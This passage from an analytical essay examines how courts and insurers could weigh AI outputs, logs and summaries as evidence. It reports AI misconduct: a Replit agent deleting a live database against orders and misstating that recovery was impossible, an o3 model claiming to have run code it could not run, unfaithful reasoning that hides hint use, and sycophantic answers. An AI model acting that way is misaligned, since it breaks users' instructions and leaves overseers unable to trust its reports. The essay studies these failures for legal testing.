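The insurer can treat the alert much like an instrument reading, but needs the saved images from 2:14 and the system's false-alarm rate in similar conditions. The images let the insurer check the alert, much as a listener standing beside a human speaker could check a statement by looking. Bellin once proposed requiring such a listener for human present sense impressions, and Richter (2012) objected that this was unnecessary and could make fact-finding less accurate. Requiring saved images is easier to defend, since storing a few seconds of video costs almost nothing.

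How far to trust the log line depends on whether the model or ordinary software wrote it. An agent acts by generating a request, such as an instruction to dial a number. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. If that software also writes the log, the line exists because a call took place. A line written by the model may look identical, but the model can write "no answer" without having requested a call. The recorded time is also less reliable when the model writes it, because logging software reads a clock, whereas a model can write "2:16" without checking one.

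The explanation at nine is the weakest of the three statements. If the manager opens a new session, the model has only the text it is given, perhaps including the log, and it produces a reason that fits. A colleague who had read the same log could do the same. If the session is the same, traces of the earlier computation may still be available, but the model may not use them when it explains itself.

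An agent can also be wrong about facts that are easy to check. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It told him he could not restore the data, but he did. The agent also said it had "panicked". People often give that reason when they apologize, but nothing linked it to the cause of the deletion.

### Experiments on stated reasoning and reported actions

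Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent's log may include it. This text is as immediate as a statement can be, so it is a good test of whether immediacy makes a statement more reliable.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. In a second experiment, they trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned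 the hint in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reported much lower figures using a different method. Models were asked pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. The same Claude model looked unreliable in the earlier study, which planted an influence that the model had reason to leave out, whereas this one looked for contradictions on ordinary questions. The earlier study is probably closer to the insurer's situation, because the insurer wants to know what influenced the agent. All these models are more than a year old, and current ones may have different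 rates.

More basically, the explanation a model gives afterward can misdescribe how it reached its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the correct answer, 95, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do in school.

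Models also report actions they never took. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, the research group Transluce (2025) tested an OpenAI model that had no tool for running code. The model repeatedly told users that it had run programs, sometimes on a laptop of its own. In one conversation, it gave a number that it said it had tested and found to be prime. When the user showed that the number was not prime, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error. It had made up both the test it reported during the task and the copying error it reported later under questioning.

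### Whether a report depends on what it describes

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets two conditions for treating a machine's report about its inner states as evidence. The report must be about the machine that produces it (the reference condition), and the reported state must have played a part in producing the report (the causation condition). A listener can learn nothing about today's weather from a recording of someone saying that it is raining, because today's weather had no part in producing the words. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same.

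Šekrst applied the conditions to statements by two families of small, openly published models about their own consciousness. One model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 answers. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 entries.

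She also looked for the source of the denials. The phrase "as an AI language model" appeared about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to the model's initial training text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used for later training. She concludes that the trained denials are no better evidence than the claims of consciousness, since nobody has shown that either depends on the state it describes.

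Her full standard also requires a report to stay the same when someone asks the question differently. To show causation by experiment, researchers must identify the state independently of the reports about it. She cites a 2025 experiment by Lindsey that comes close. Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The best models detected it about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false positives. That is too unreliable for an insurer, but it shows that a model's report about itself can sometimes meet the causation condition.

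Šekrst's largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and she did not study alerts or logs. The conditions still apply well to these cases because she took them from philosophical work on testimony and self-reference in people. The cold-room alert's link to the door can be tested in the same way, although the alert is not strictly a self-report.

| Statement | Is it about the right thing? | Does it depend on what it reports? |
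|---|---|---|
| "Door open, nobody in room" | Check that the images came from this room and not from a mislabeled camera | Show the system similar footage with the door shut; the alert should not appear |
| "Called technician, no answer" | Check that this agent wrote the line, if several agents share the log | Disable the telephone connection in a test; the line should change |
| "I expected the room to stay cold enough" | Check that the model answering at nine is the one that acted at 2:16 | Identify the expectation inside the model, alter it and see whether the explanation changes |

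The log line is easier to test than a claim of consciousness because the telephone company's records show whether the call took place. The agent's supposed expectation left no trace outside the model, and an insurer could not order the experiment in the last row.

An easier experiment is to recreate the situation at 2:16 with the temperature rising faster. If the agent then calls the backup technician, temperature probably did affect its decision. But that evidence would come from the new trial, and the insurer could get it without believing the explanation.

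## Testing an AI that cannot be cross-examined or no longer exists

The pharmacy's insurer could recreate the events in the cold room only if someone could still run the agent's model, and often nobody can. Suppose a fire destroys the kitchen of Ines Costa's restaurant in March. Her insurer uploads 40 photographs to an AI system, which answers, "Probably deliberate. Burn patterns suggest an accelerant near the back door." The insurer refuses to pay. When Costa's lawyer asks to test the system in November, the vendor has already replaced the model, and the insurer has kept only the answer.

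Courts face a similar problem when a witness dies or disappears. Rule 804 sets out when a person counts as unavailable and which of her statements a court may then admit. The rule does not cover AI output, because only a person can be a declarant, but it helps in deciding what should happen when a model is lost.

### When a source is unavailable

Under the text of Rule 804 that the University of Iowa publishes, a declarant is unavailable if:

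- a privilege excuses her from testifying;
- she refuses to testify despite a court order;
- she testifies that she does not remember the subject;
- death or illness prevents her from testifying;
- the party offering her statement cannot bring her to court by reasonable means.

Judges scrutinize a witness's excuses for not testifying. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code (2013), a judge must rule on a claim of privilege, and a witness who claims to have forgotten must come to court and answer questions about it. A vendor who says an AI cannot be questioned should face the same scrutiny.

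| Ground for a person | Counterpart for an AI | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The owner refuses access, citing trade secrets | Whether a confidentiality order or a supervised test would protect the secrets |
| Refusal despite a court order | The owner ignores an order to allow testing | Whether the party relying on the output can put pressure on the owner |
| Lack of memory | Nobody can reproduce the output because the prompt or settings are missing | Whether the vendor or a backup still has them |
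| Death or illness | The developer has retired the model | Whether the developer deleted the model or only stopped offering it |
| Absence despite reasonable efforts | An update has replaced the model under the same product name | Whether the vendor can still run the old version |

A retired model may still exist. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights (the adjustable values that make up a model) of all its publicly released models for as long as the company lasts.

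A silent update is easy to miss because the product still works. Costa's lawyer could upload the same photographs in November, get an answer, and think she had tested the AI that produced the insurer's evidence, when she had tested an updated version of it.

### Earlier tests, apologies and deleted logs

The hearsay exception for former testimony carries over best to AI. It admits what an unavailable witness said at an earlier trial, hearing or deposition if the party now facing the testimony, or in a civil case that party's predecessor in interest, had an opportunity and a similar motive to question her then. According to the drafters' notes in the U.S. Code, this exception does not need special circumstances to replace the oath and cross-examination, because the witness was under oath and could be cross-examined. The later court loses only the chance to observe the witness's demeanor, and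 a model has no demeanor to observe.

The AI counterpart of former testimony is an earlier test of the same version by someone who wanted to find its faults. Suppose another restaurant owner sued the insurer in January, and her expert spent a week trying to make the system mistake grease fires for arson. If he seldom succeeded, his results would be reasonable evidence against Costa, although a court applying the rule strictly might object that the other owner was not her predecessor. The vendor's own tests would not qualify, because the vendor wanted the product to pass. Former testimony contains the witness's account of the event in dispute, but even the expert's tests show only how the system performed on other kitchens.

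The exception for statements against interest does not apply to a model's statements, because a model has no money to lose and cannot go to prison. If the system apologizes after Costa's lawyer tells it that it was wrong, the apology proves nothing. It would be much better evidence if the vendor issued a notice admitting that the March version confused smoke stains with burn patterns, because the vendor could lose customers by admitting it.

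Rule 804 also has an exception for forfeiture by wrongdoing. If a party wrongfully causes a declarant's absence, or acquiesces in it, intending to keep her from testifying, the other side may use her statements against that party. For example, a defendant who has a witness killed to silence her cannot keep her statements out by objecting that he never cross-examined her. According to a proposal published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the judge need only find the wrongdoing more likely than not, and the exception applies in civil cases and to wrongdoing by the government.

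Under Rule 804, a party cannot benefit from a witness's absence if it wrongfully caused that absence to prevent testimony. The same principle should apply to anyone who destroys a model or its logs to prevent a test. Suppose the system first answered "Cause unclear", an employee reran it until the answer was arson, and the insurer deleted the log after Costa complained. If a screenshot of the first answer survives, Costa should be able to use it even though nobody can reproduce it, and the insurer should not be able to use the arson answer.

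Intent is the hard part to prove, since most logs are deleted routinely and most models are retired because the vendor has a better one. Under Rule 37(e), the federal civil rule on lost electronic records, a judge may also tell jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavorable to a party only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Someone deciding Costa's claim outside court could reasonably be stricter with the insurer, because it knew in March that it was refusing a claim based on this answer and could have saved the prompt for almost nothing.

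### Roth's alternatives to cross-examination

Even if the March model still existed, questioning it on the witness stand would achieve little. In a 2025 interview with the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Roth said that calling a system's programmer to testify is not enough either. The programmer may know broadly how the system works but not what it produced earlier or how it would respond to different facts. She pointed out that nobody would start running software in a bank or an elevator based only on a programmer's testimony.

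In *Machine Testimony*, Roth traces a machine's errors to the people who design it, supply its inputs and operate it, as well as to the machine itself. A well-designed system could mislead Costa's insurer if an employee uploaded only the photographs of the back door. Machines can also learn to mislead without anyone programming them to. In one experiment, robots competing for food learned to suppress information that would have led others to it.

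Some of Roth's safeguards apply before any dispute begins. California, for example, requires technicians to check breath-alcohol machines regularly against samples of known concentration. Before trial, she would require the party offering a machine's conclusion to disclose its basis and the results of earlier runs. The opponent could then try other inputs and assumptions on the machine, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert, and use any inconsistent outputs against it at trial. She does not want a general rule excluding the output of complex machines, because it would keep out accurate tools such as Google Earth.

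Roth applied these ideas to Rule 707 in written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing on Proposed Amendments* (2026). She asked the committee to tell judges to consider whether independent researchers can get a license to test the system, and whether its owner has disclosed as much as a human expert would have to. Both points appear in the committee's later draft note. She also argued that warning jurors about computer errors is no substitute for examining the system. She thought it would be reasonable to put the rule aside for 12 to 24 months while courts dealt with more cases.

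### Six steps for testing an output

If the vendor can still run the March version, Costa's lawyer could test the answer in six steps.

| Step | In Costa's case | Danger it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the exact version, settings and full prompt | Ask for everything the model received, including hidden instructions | Falsehood by design, if the instructions favor the insurer |
| Rerun it many times | Submit the same photographs and prompt 100 times | Analytical error, where the answer depends on chance |
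| Reword the question | Ask "How did this fire start?" in several ways | Unclear wording, in the question or the answer |
| Reverse the slant | Ask for signs of an accident instead of signs of arson | The counterpart of insincerity, an answer that follows the user's wishes |
| Use cases with known answers | Submit photographs of fires whose causes are certain | Analytical error and faulty recall of training material |
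| Seek independent validation | Find tests by people with no stake in the product | Falsehood by design, and errors that the vendor missed or left out |

The full prompt can be hard to assemble. William Carlucci, a lawyer who submitted testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, warned that AI tools can adapt to a user's past inputs, so the same question may produce a different answer when asked from another account. Another lawyer, Mark Abramowitz, pointed out that many programs pass material to ChatGPT for processing. Costa's lawyer may therefore need records from a company the insurer has never dealt with.

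Rerunning a prompt often produces a different answer, even at temperature zero. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and at zero the software always picks the most probable one. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked an openly available model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The cause was tiny rounding differences that depended on how many other requests the server was processing. After he changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 texts were identical.

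The texts first diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 of them gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a tester should compare claims rather than wording. But a model's conclusions can change too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme repeatedly gave leading models the same summaries of real legal disputes, also at temperature zero. The models sometimes chose one party as the winner and sometimes the other.

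A handful of matching answers is weak evidence of stability. If a system gives a different conclusion with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of *n* matching answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives a rough upper limit for *p*:

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 30 matching answers, the system might still give a different answer up to 10 percent of the time. After 100, that limit falls to about 3 percent.

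Costa's lawyer also needs to know how many times the insurer ran the system before getting the answer it used. If the system classifies this fire as deliberate in only 20 percent of runs, an insurer that runs it ten times has about an 89 percent chance of getting that answer at least once.

Changes to a prompt that would mean nothing to a person can affect a model's answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024), Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that one model's accuracy differed by as much as 76 percentage points depending on formatting details such as spacing and punctuation. That model, Llama 2 13B, is old and small. Current models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but the insurer would have to show that for its own system.

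Slant matters more in a dispute because one side usually writes the prompt. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments. The comments were more favorable when users said they liked an argument and harsher when they said they disliked it.

If the insurer asked for signs of arson, a list of such signs follows the request and is not necessarily an error. The tester should therefore check whether the overall conclusion changes from "deliberate" to "accidental" when the request changes. If it does, the conclusion mostly reflects what the insurer's employee typed.

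**Known answers.** The test cases must include both fires that were set deliberately and fires that were not, because a system that calls every fire deliberate would get a perfect score on arson cases alone. A 2023 test of GPT-4 had this flaw. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that the model's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version almost none, so neither was good at telling primes from other numbers.

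The test cases should also resemble the one in dispute. Roth complains that developers often validate DNA software under easier conditions than real casework. In Costa's case, clear photographs of burned living rooms would be a poor substitute for photographs of wet, smoke-blackened kitchens.

A known-answer test can be simple. Roth's testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules mentions a 2025 case in which a witness had used an Apple AirTag to track a missing piece of mail to a mail carrier's house. The court let her describe how accurate the AirTag had been in her own trial run, although she was not an expert.

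Independent validation requires access that outsiders often cannot get. Roth told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that Berkeley researchers had asked to license two leading DNA programs, and that the owner of TrueAllele refused while the owner of STRmix set impossible conditions. Outside review can find many errors. An expert who read the source code of a breath-alcohol machine used in New Jersey reported 19,500, nine of which he thought could affect a reading. According to Roth, the state's highest court ordered changes to the program. Source code would be less useful for a language model, whose behavior depends mostly on its weights, so researchers would need to run the model.

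### Consistent and wrong

Rerunning a model can show that an answer was a fluke, but a consistent answer can still be false. For decades, many fire investigators took a web of fine cracks in window glass as a sign that an accelerant had heated it quickly. Experiments in the early 1990s showed that the cracks form when hot glass cools suddenly, for example when firefighters spray it with water. A model trained on old fire reports could repeat the investigators' mistake in all 100 runs, however the lawyer phrased the question.

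Known-answer tests can catch this mistake, but only if the answers do not come from the same investigators. The best test cases would be fires that researchers started themselves.

Comparing the results of different systems can also reveal a problem. In 2011 someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York, and police suspected Nick Hillary, a former boyfriend of the boy's mother. Analysts could not tell whether Hillary had contributed to a mixture of DNA under the boy's fingernail. Roth recounts that the program TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. A new district attorney then tried another program, STRmix, which estimated that a random person was 300,000 times less likely than Hillary to be a contributor. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state laboratory had not completed the required validation studies, and Hillary was acquitted. Rerunning only one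 of the programs might have produced the same result every time, without revealing the disagreement.

Roth suggests that courts might require a second machine to confirm some results. That requirement would have ended the case against Hillary before trial. But confirmation is weak evidence if both systems rely on the same mistaken assumption, as two language models trained on the same fire reports easily could.

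This also limits what Costa can learn from the November model. If its output is that the fire was accidental, Costa has reason to doubt the March answer, but the update may have introduced a new error. Matching answers may come from an error carried over from the March version. With that version gone, the best remaining test is to give the photographs to a human fire investigator without revealing the AI's answer.

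### Attacking and rescuing an absent source

Once a court admits hearsay, Rule 806 lets the opponent attack the absent declarant's credibility as if she had testified. vLex's *§ 31.12 Impeachment of Declarants* quotes the drafters' reasoning that such a declarant "is in effect a witness". The opponent can show that she was biased, had poor eyesight, or contradicted herself. Rule 806 does not require that she get a chance to explain a contradiction, as a live witness normally would. The other side may then offer evidence to support her credibility.

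Roth told the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that a very easy change to Rule 806 would let parties attack a machine's credibility in the same way. The rule admits inconsistent statements no matter when the declarant made them, so outputs that Costa's lawyer obtained after the lawsuit began could count if they came from the March version. The November model is a different source, so its disagreement does not show that the March version contradicted itself.

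An inconsistent output is also easier to manufacture than an inconsistent human statement, because a lawyer who keeps rerunning and rewording a prompt can probably get a contradiction from almost any model. Both sides should therefore disclose all their runs. If 97 of 100 answers attribute the fire to arson, the other three show that the system is not perfectly stable, but the insurer can fairly use the 97 to defend the system.

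If the law treated AI output as hearsay, Rule 807, the residual exception, could allow a court to admit a useful statement from an unavailable source. The six steps would help a judge decide whether the statement is trustworthy enough. The insurer would have more trouble meeting the condition about better evidence, because it still has the photographs and can hire an investigator.

The rule also requires notice to the other side, including the substance of the statement and the declarant's name. The House of Representatives removed an earlier version of the exception because it feared that unpredictable rulings would make trials hard to prepare for. Congress restored it with a notice requirement, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. For an AI, the exact version and settings would take the place of the declarant's name, since a product name may cover several models.

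### Criminal cases and the right to confront

Suppose prosecutors charge Costa with arson after a police investigator runs the photographs through the March version. Passing all six steps might not be enough, because Costa would also be protected by the Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause. The clause covers testimonial hearsay, which roughly means statements made mainly to provide evidence for a prosecution. Since 2004 the Supreme Court has held that a judge's finding that such a statement is reliable cannot replace cross-examination. The witness must testify, or must be unavailable and have already faced the chance of cross-examination by the defendant. A human's statement could therefore satisfy Rule 807 and still be inadmissible.

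In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered testimony from a substitute witness. Elizabeth Rast, a laboratory analyst, had tested items seized from Jason Smith and identified illegal drugs. She left the laboratory before the trial, so prosecutors called Greggory Longoni, who had not performed the tests. He told the jury what Rast's records showed and then gave what he called an independent opinion. The Court rejected Arizona's argument that Rast's statements only explained his reasoning, because they could support his opinion only if they were true. It left the state court to decide whether her statements were testimonial.

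If the police investigator in Costa's case tells the jury that an AI found signs of an accelerant, he is in much the same position as Longoni. The investigator did not make the finding, which supports his opinion only if it is true. But Rast was a person, and the Court has not decided whether an AI's conclusion can be testimonial. It has hinted that raw machine results may fall outside the clause. If an AI's conclusion does too, police could avoid confrontation by replacing an analyst with a machine.

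Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, argues that courts should treat a machine's statement as testimonial when police substitute it for a human's in a way that undermines the right to confront. In his view, disclosing the system's code would not be enough even if the system were perfectly reliable, because the Confrontation Clause also protects the defendant's dignity, and a person should have to face her and answer for the accusation.

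Coleman would require prosecutors to call a "proximate witness", someone closely connected to the system. Courts would consider how involved the person was in producing the statement, how well they know the system, whether they can represent it and how responsible they are for it. An engineer who helped design an evidence-collecting robot and maintains it might qualify. A laboratory could assign someone to review each automated report and testify about it. If nobody qualified, the court would exclude the statement.

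The proposal makes someone responsible for the accusation, but it does less to ensure that the accusation is accurate. The engineer may be unable to explain why the model reported an accelerant in Costa's kitchen, and a reviewer may have checked little more than the spelling. In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a substitute analyst's testimony partly because he could not tell the jury what the original analyst had observed. A witness for an AI has a similar weakness.

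Roth also thinks that a machine can sometimes be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment, but she interprets the right to confront witnesses as a meaningful chance to challenge the machine's credibility. That would give Costa access to the system and its earlier outputs. One of the additional protections Coleman mentions is a "human-plus" approach, which would require prosecutors to produce both a person and the machine. This seems best when someone's liberty is at stake, because the person can answer for the decision to rely on the output and the defense can test the model. If the vendor has deleted the March version, the investigator can still explain what he uploaded and why he believed the answer, but he cannot tell the jury what the model would have answered if he had asked about an accident.

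## Deciding whether to exclude a claim or give it less weight

Someone who cannot test a claim can exclude it or give it less weight than the testimony of a witness who had answered questions. American law excludes hearsay by default, with exceptions. Many government agencies admit hearsay but give it less weight, and the civil courts of England and Wales have done so under a general rule since 1997.

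Suppose a landlord in Leeds sues a former tenant, Tom Reed, for £3,000 after water ruined a kitchen floor. A plumber had phoned the letting agency, where an AI system answers calls and files a summary of each one. The summary reads, "Plumber reports tenant had removed the valve under the sink." The landlord offers the summary as evidence and does not call the plumber as a witness.

### Admitting hearsay with notice

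Under the *Civil Evidence Act 1995*, an English civil court may not exclude evidence on the ground that it is hearsay, however many people it has passed through. The landlord must give Reed reasonable notice that he plans to use hearsay and, if Reed asks, provide details. If he doesn't, the judge can still consider the summary but may give it less weight and order him to pay costs. The Act also allows for court rules that would let Reed call the plumber and cross-examine him. If the plumber does not testify, Reed may still attack his credibility, much as Rule 806 allows in the United States.

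Section 4 of the Act requires judges to consider anything that bears on the reliability of hearsay, and it lists six considerations in particular. The table applies them to the AI summary.

| Consideration in section 4 | Questions about the summary |
|---|---|
| (a) Whether the party could reasonably have produced the person who made the original statement | Is the plumber available? If a claim is the AI's own, can the landlord let Reed test the system? |
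| (b) Whether the person made the statement at the time of the events | Did the plumber phone from the kitchen or three weeks later? |
| (c) Whether the evidence involves multiple hearsay | Did the plumber see that the valve was missing, or did the landlord tell him? Did one AI system summarize another's summary? |
| (d) Whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent | Had the plumber fitted the valve badly himself? Who wrote the system's instructions? |
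| (e) Whether the statement was an edited account, or made with someone else or for a particular purpose | What does the summary leave out, and what did the instructions ask for? |
| (f) Whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent proper evaluation of the evidence | Did the agency keep the summary and delete the recording? |

Consideration (b) is easy to misapply to AI. The system may have written its summary seconds after the call ended, but the memory it summarized was still three weeks old. Consideration (e) applies to every AI summary, since a summary is an edited account, so the judge needs to ask whether the editing could matter here. If the plumber actually said that the tenant had removed the valve "or it had worked loose", the summary left out the words that might have cleared Reed.

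The list does not include error rates, which are probably the most important fact about an AI's own statement. A judge can still consider them, because section 4 covers any circumstance that bears on reliability. But the Act does not rank or weight the considerations, so two judges could reasonably give the same summary very different weight.

It is unclear whether the Act treats an AI's own statement as hearsay. It defines hearsay as a statement "made otherwise than by a person while giving oral evidence in the proceedings", and a statement as any representation of fact or opinion, "however made". Read literally, those words could cover a chatbot's conclusion, whereas Rule 801 does not. But the Act also defines the "original statement" as one made by a person, and English courts have generally treated readings from instruments as direct evidence, not hearsay. The answer matters less than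 it would in the United States, because the court would not exclude the conclusion as hearsay either way. It mainly affects whether the landlord must give notice and whether the judge must consider the factors in section 4.

The section 4 list is also useful outside ordinary civil trials. Judiciary UK's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) recommends it to coroners, who investigate certain deaths. The law sheet warns that some evidence may be so affected by false motives that it would be dangerous to give it much weight. Giving evidence less weight can therefore have nearly the same effect as excluding it.

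### Whether mock jurors discount hearsay

Admitting hearsay is safe only if the people who hear it reduce its weight by roughly the right amount. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by using mock jurors, volunteers who read or watch a made-up case and judge it.

In 1991 Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos gave volunteers versions of a trial transcript that varied the strength of the hearsay by changing how confident the witness was and how well the absent speaker could have seen the crime. The volunteers rated strong hearsay as more important to their decision than weak hearsay, but were no more likely to convict after strong hearsay than after none. Landsman and Rakos thought the volunteers might have been skeptical of hearsay, though they did not test whether the volunteers trusted it significantly less than the other evidence.

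In *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992) used witnesses whose memory lapses were real. Graduate students watched film scenes of a lawyer meeting his client and described them on video one day, two days or a week later. Other students watched those descriptions and repeated them on video after a further day or week. The researchers showed the videos to 162 undergraduates, who judged whether the lawyer had helped his client invent a defense. All the undergraduates saw an eyewitness, and most also saw a hearsay witness.

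The undergraduates rated the accuracy of eyewitnesses at 5.36 on average and that of hearsay witnesses at 4.19. They also rated hearsay witnesses who had waited a day as more accurate than those who had waited a week (4.69 versus 3.54), although nobody had told them about the delays. Those who had waited a day did recall more events correctly, 13 on average compared with fewer than five. The undergraduates did not notice comparable differences among the eyewitnesses, even though one recalled 30 events and another only 11. None of this significantly affected their verdicts, so it is unclear how much their skepticism would matter in a real case.

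The law professor Justin Sevier tested longer chains in 2015. He asked 149 people online to read about an employee who saw a theft at a convenience store. In one version the employee testified, and in the others his account came from the manager, from the owner who had heard it from the manager, or from a co-owner who had heard it from the owner. Participants' average rating of how likely the defendant was to be guilty, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.48 when the employee testified and fell to 4.31, 3.21 and 2.51 as the chain grew. The odds of a guilty verdict were almost ten times higher when the employee testified than when the co-owner did.

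Sevier (2023), in *Evidence-Based Hearsay*, repeated the experiment with 156 people and found a similar pattern. Their ratings of the evidence's strength fell from 4.09 to 3.23, 2.88 and 2.15. In another experiment, with 118 people, he tested whether the reason for a witness's absence mattered. The witness was a customer who had called 911. Participants rated his identification of the thief at 5.51 when he testified, 4.69 when he had died before the trial, and 3.83 when the prosecutor had kept him away because he would make a poor witness. Participants in both experiments were in effect applying considerations (a), (c) and (f) without knowing section 4.

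These experiments show that people discount hearsay, but not that they discount it by the right amount. In his 2015 article, Sevier acknowledged that no study had compared jurors' judgments with a calculation of how much the evidence should have changed their minds. Jurors may even give good hearsay too little weight. Kovera and colleagues describe an experiment by Peter Miene and others in which adding hearsay to circumstantial evidence did not significantly raise the conviction rate, although the hearsay witness gave almost the same facts as an eyewitness.

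### Fairness as a separate reason to exclude

People may object to hearsay more because it seems unfair than because it seems inaccurate. Sevier (2023) had 122 people read about a treason trial modeled on that of Sir Walter Raleigh, who was convicted in 1603 largely on the confession of a man who never appeared in court. When the accuser testified, 52.5 percent were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2 percent when the prosecution used only his written confession. About two-thirds of the people dissatisfied with the written-confession version gave unfairness, rather than inaccuracy, as their main reason.

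Kovera and colleagues found no such effect. Their undergraduates were about as satisfied after good hearsay as after none. The results probably differ because the undergraduates always saw a live eyewitness as well, while the Raleigh defendant never faced his main accuser.

Sevier proposes excluding hearsay that accuses a party of wrongdoing and usually admitting other hearsay. In his pilot study, 124 people rated the fairness of a murder trial. The average rating was 4.66 when the accuser testified, 3.44 when a friend of the accuser repeated the accusation, and 5.09 when the prosecution relied instead on a phone company's report placing the defendant's phone near the crime.

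By that standard, the plumber's remark is an accusation against Reed, and the judge should exclude it. An AI's own conclusion that Reed caused the leak is harder to classify, because Sevier's definition covers statements that "intentionally" implicate someone, and it is doubtful that an AI intends anything. People might accept such a conclusion as readily as they accepted the phone report. But Reed would have the same complaint about both accusations, that he cannot question their source.

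### Whether people discount what an AI says

People may not discount an AI's statements the way they discount human hearsay. The undergraduates in the 1992 experiment could hear how little some witnesses remembered. An AI system can turn a vague account into a fluent paragraph, which hides that clue from the reader.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities, people's estimates improved.

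*Objection Overruled!* (Eike Schneiders and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice with a total of 288 people. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, and about equally willing when they did. Neither paper tested how people treat an AI's report of a disputed fact, such as who removed a valve, so both are only indirect evidence about how a judge would read the summary.

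Reed might also claim that the agency's recording of the plumber is fake. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, tried to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts as authentic or AI-generated. Overall they did slightly worse than chance, and legal training did not help. They were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. A judge in Leeds should therefore look to the phone company's records and the history of the file, rather than try to settle Reed's objection by listening closely to the recording.

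### Excluding weak evidence to get better evidence

There is an argument for excluding the summary even if the judge would give it exactly the weight it deserves. Exclusion gives the landlord a reason to produce the recording or call the plumber, evidence that the judge cannot recover just by weighing the summary well.

This argument comes from Dale Nance, who developed it partly in response to *United States v. Gonzales-Benitez*, a 1976 drug case. Prosecutors had a witness describe conversations that were on tape, and the defendants objected that the tapes were the best evidence. The appeals court rejected the objection because the rule the defendants relied on applies only when a party is trying to prove what a document or recording contains. Nance argued that the court should have considered whether his broader best evidence principle allows a trial judge to refuse such testimony, though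 he did not argue that the defendants should have won. The same issue arises when someone offers an AI summary of a conversation while the recording is still on a server.

*Refining Conditional Probative Value*, a response to Nance, describes an "expansionary" side of his principle. It can justify excluding evidence that would help the factfinder more than mislead her, in the hope of getting better evidence. Rule 403 ordinarily would not exclude such evidence.

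Parties need the push because they choose what the factfinder sees. Nance points out in *Missing Evidence* that they have a strong incentive to filter what they collect. The landlord may know that the plumber, if questioned, would admit that the valve could have worked loose. Suppose the judge would be 60 percent sure that Reed was responsible after properly discounting the summary, but only 30 percent sure after hearing the plumber. The landlord would rather rely on the summary and accept the discount. Exclusion removes that option, although a judge using section 4 could achieve much the same by treating the plumber's unexplained absence as a reason to doubt the summary.

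In another work, Nance describes a limit that section 4 does not mention. A party generally need not produce an item that its opponent can reasonably obtain, though this is qualified in criminal cases. If Reed can phone the plumber himself, the landlord has less of a duty to do so. The limit rarely excuses a party that used an AI system, because that party usually controls the recordings, prompts and logs.

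Excluding a claim also cannot get anyone to produce better evidence if that evidence no longer exists. Someone deciding outside court can account for this by asking for the recording and setting a deadline. If the agency has the recording and refuses to hand it over, she can ignore the summary. If the recording is gone for an innocent reason, she can consider the summary but give it less weight.

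### A worked example

The arithmetic below shows how large a discount should be. All the figures are illustrative.

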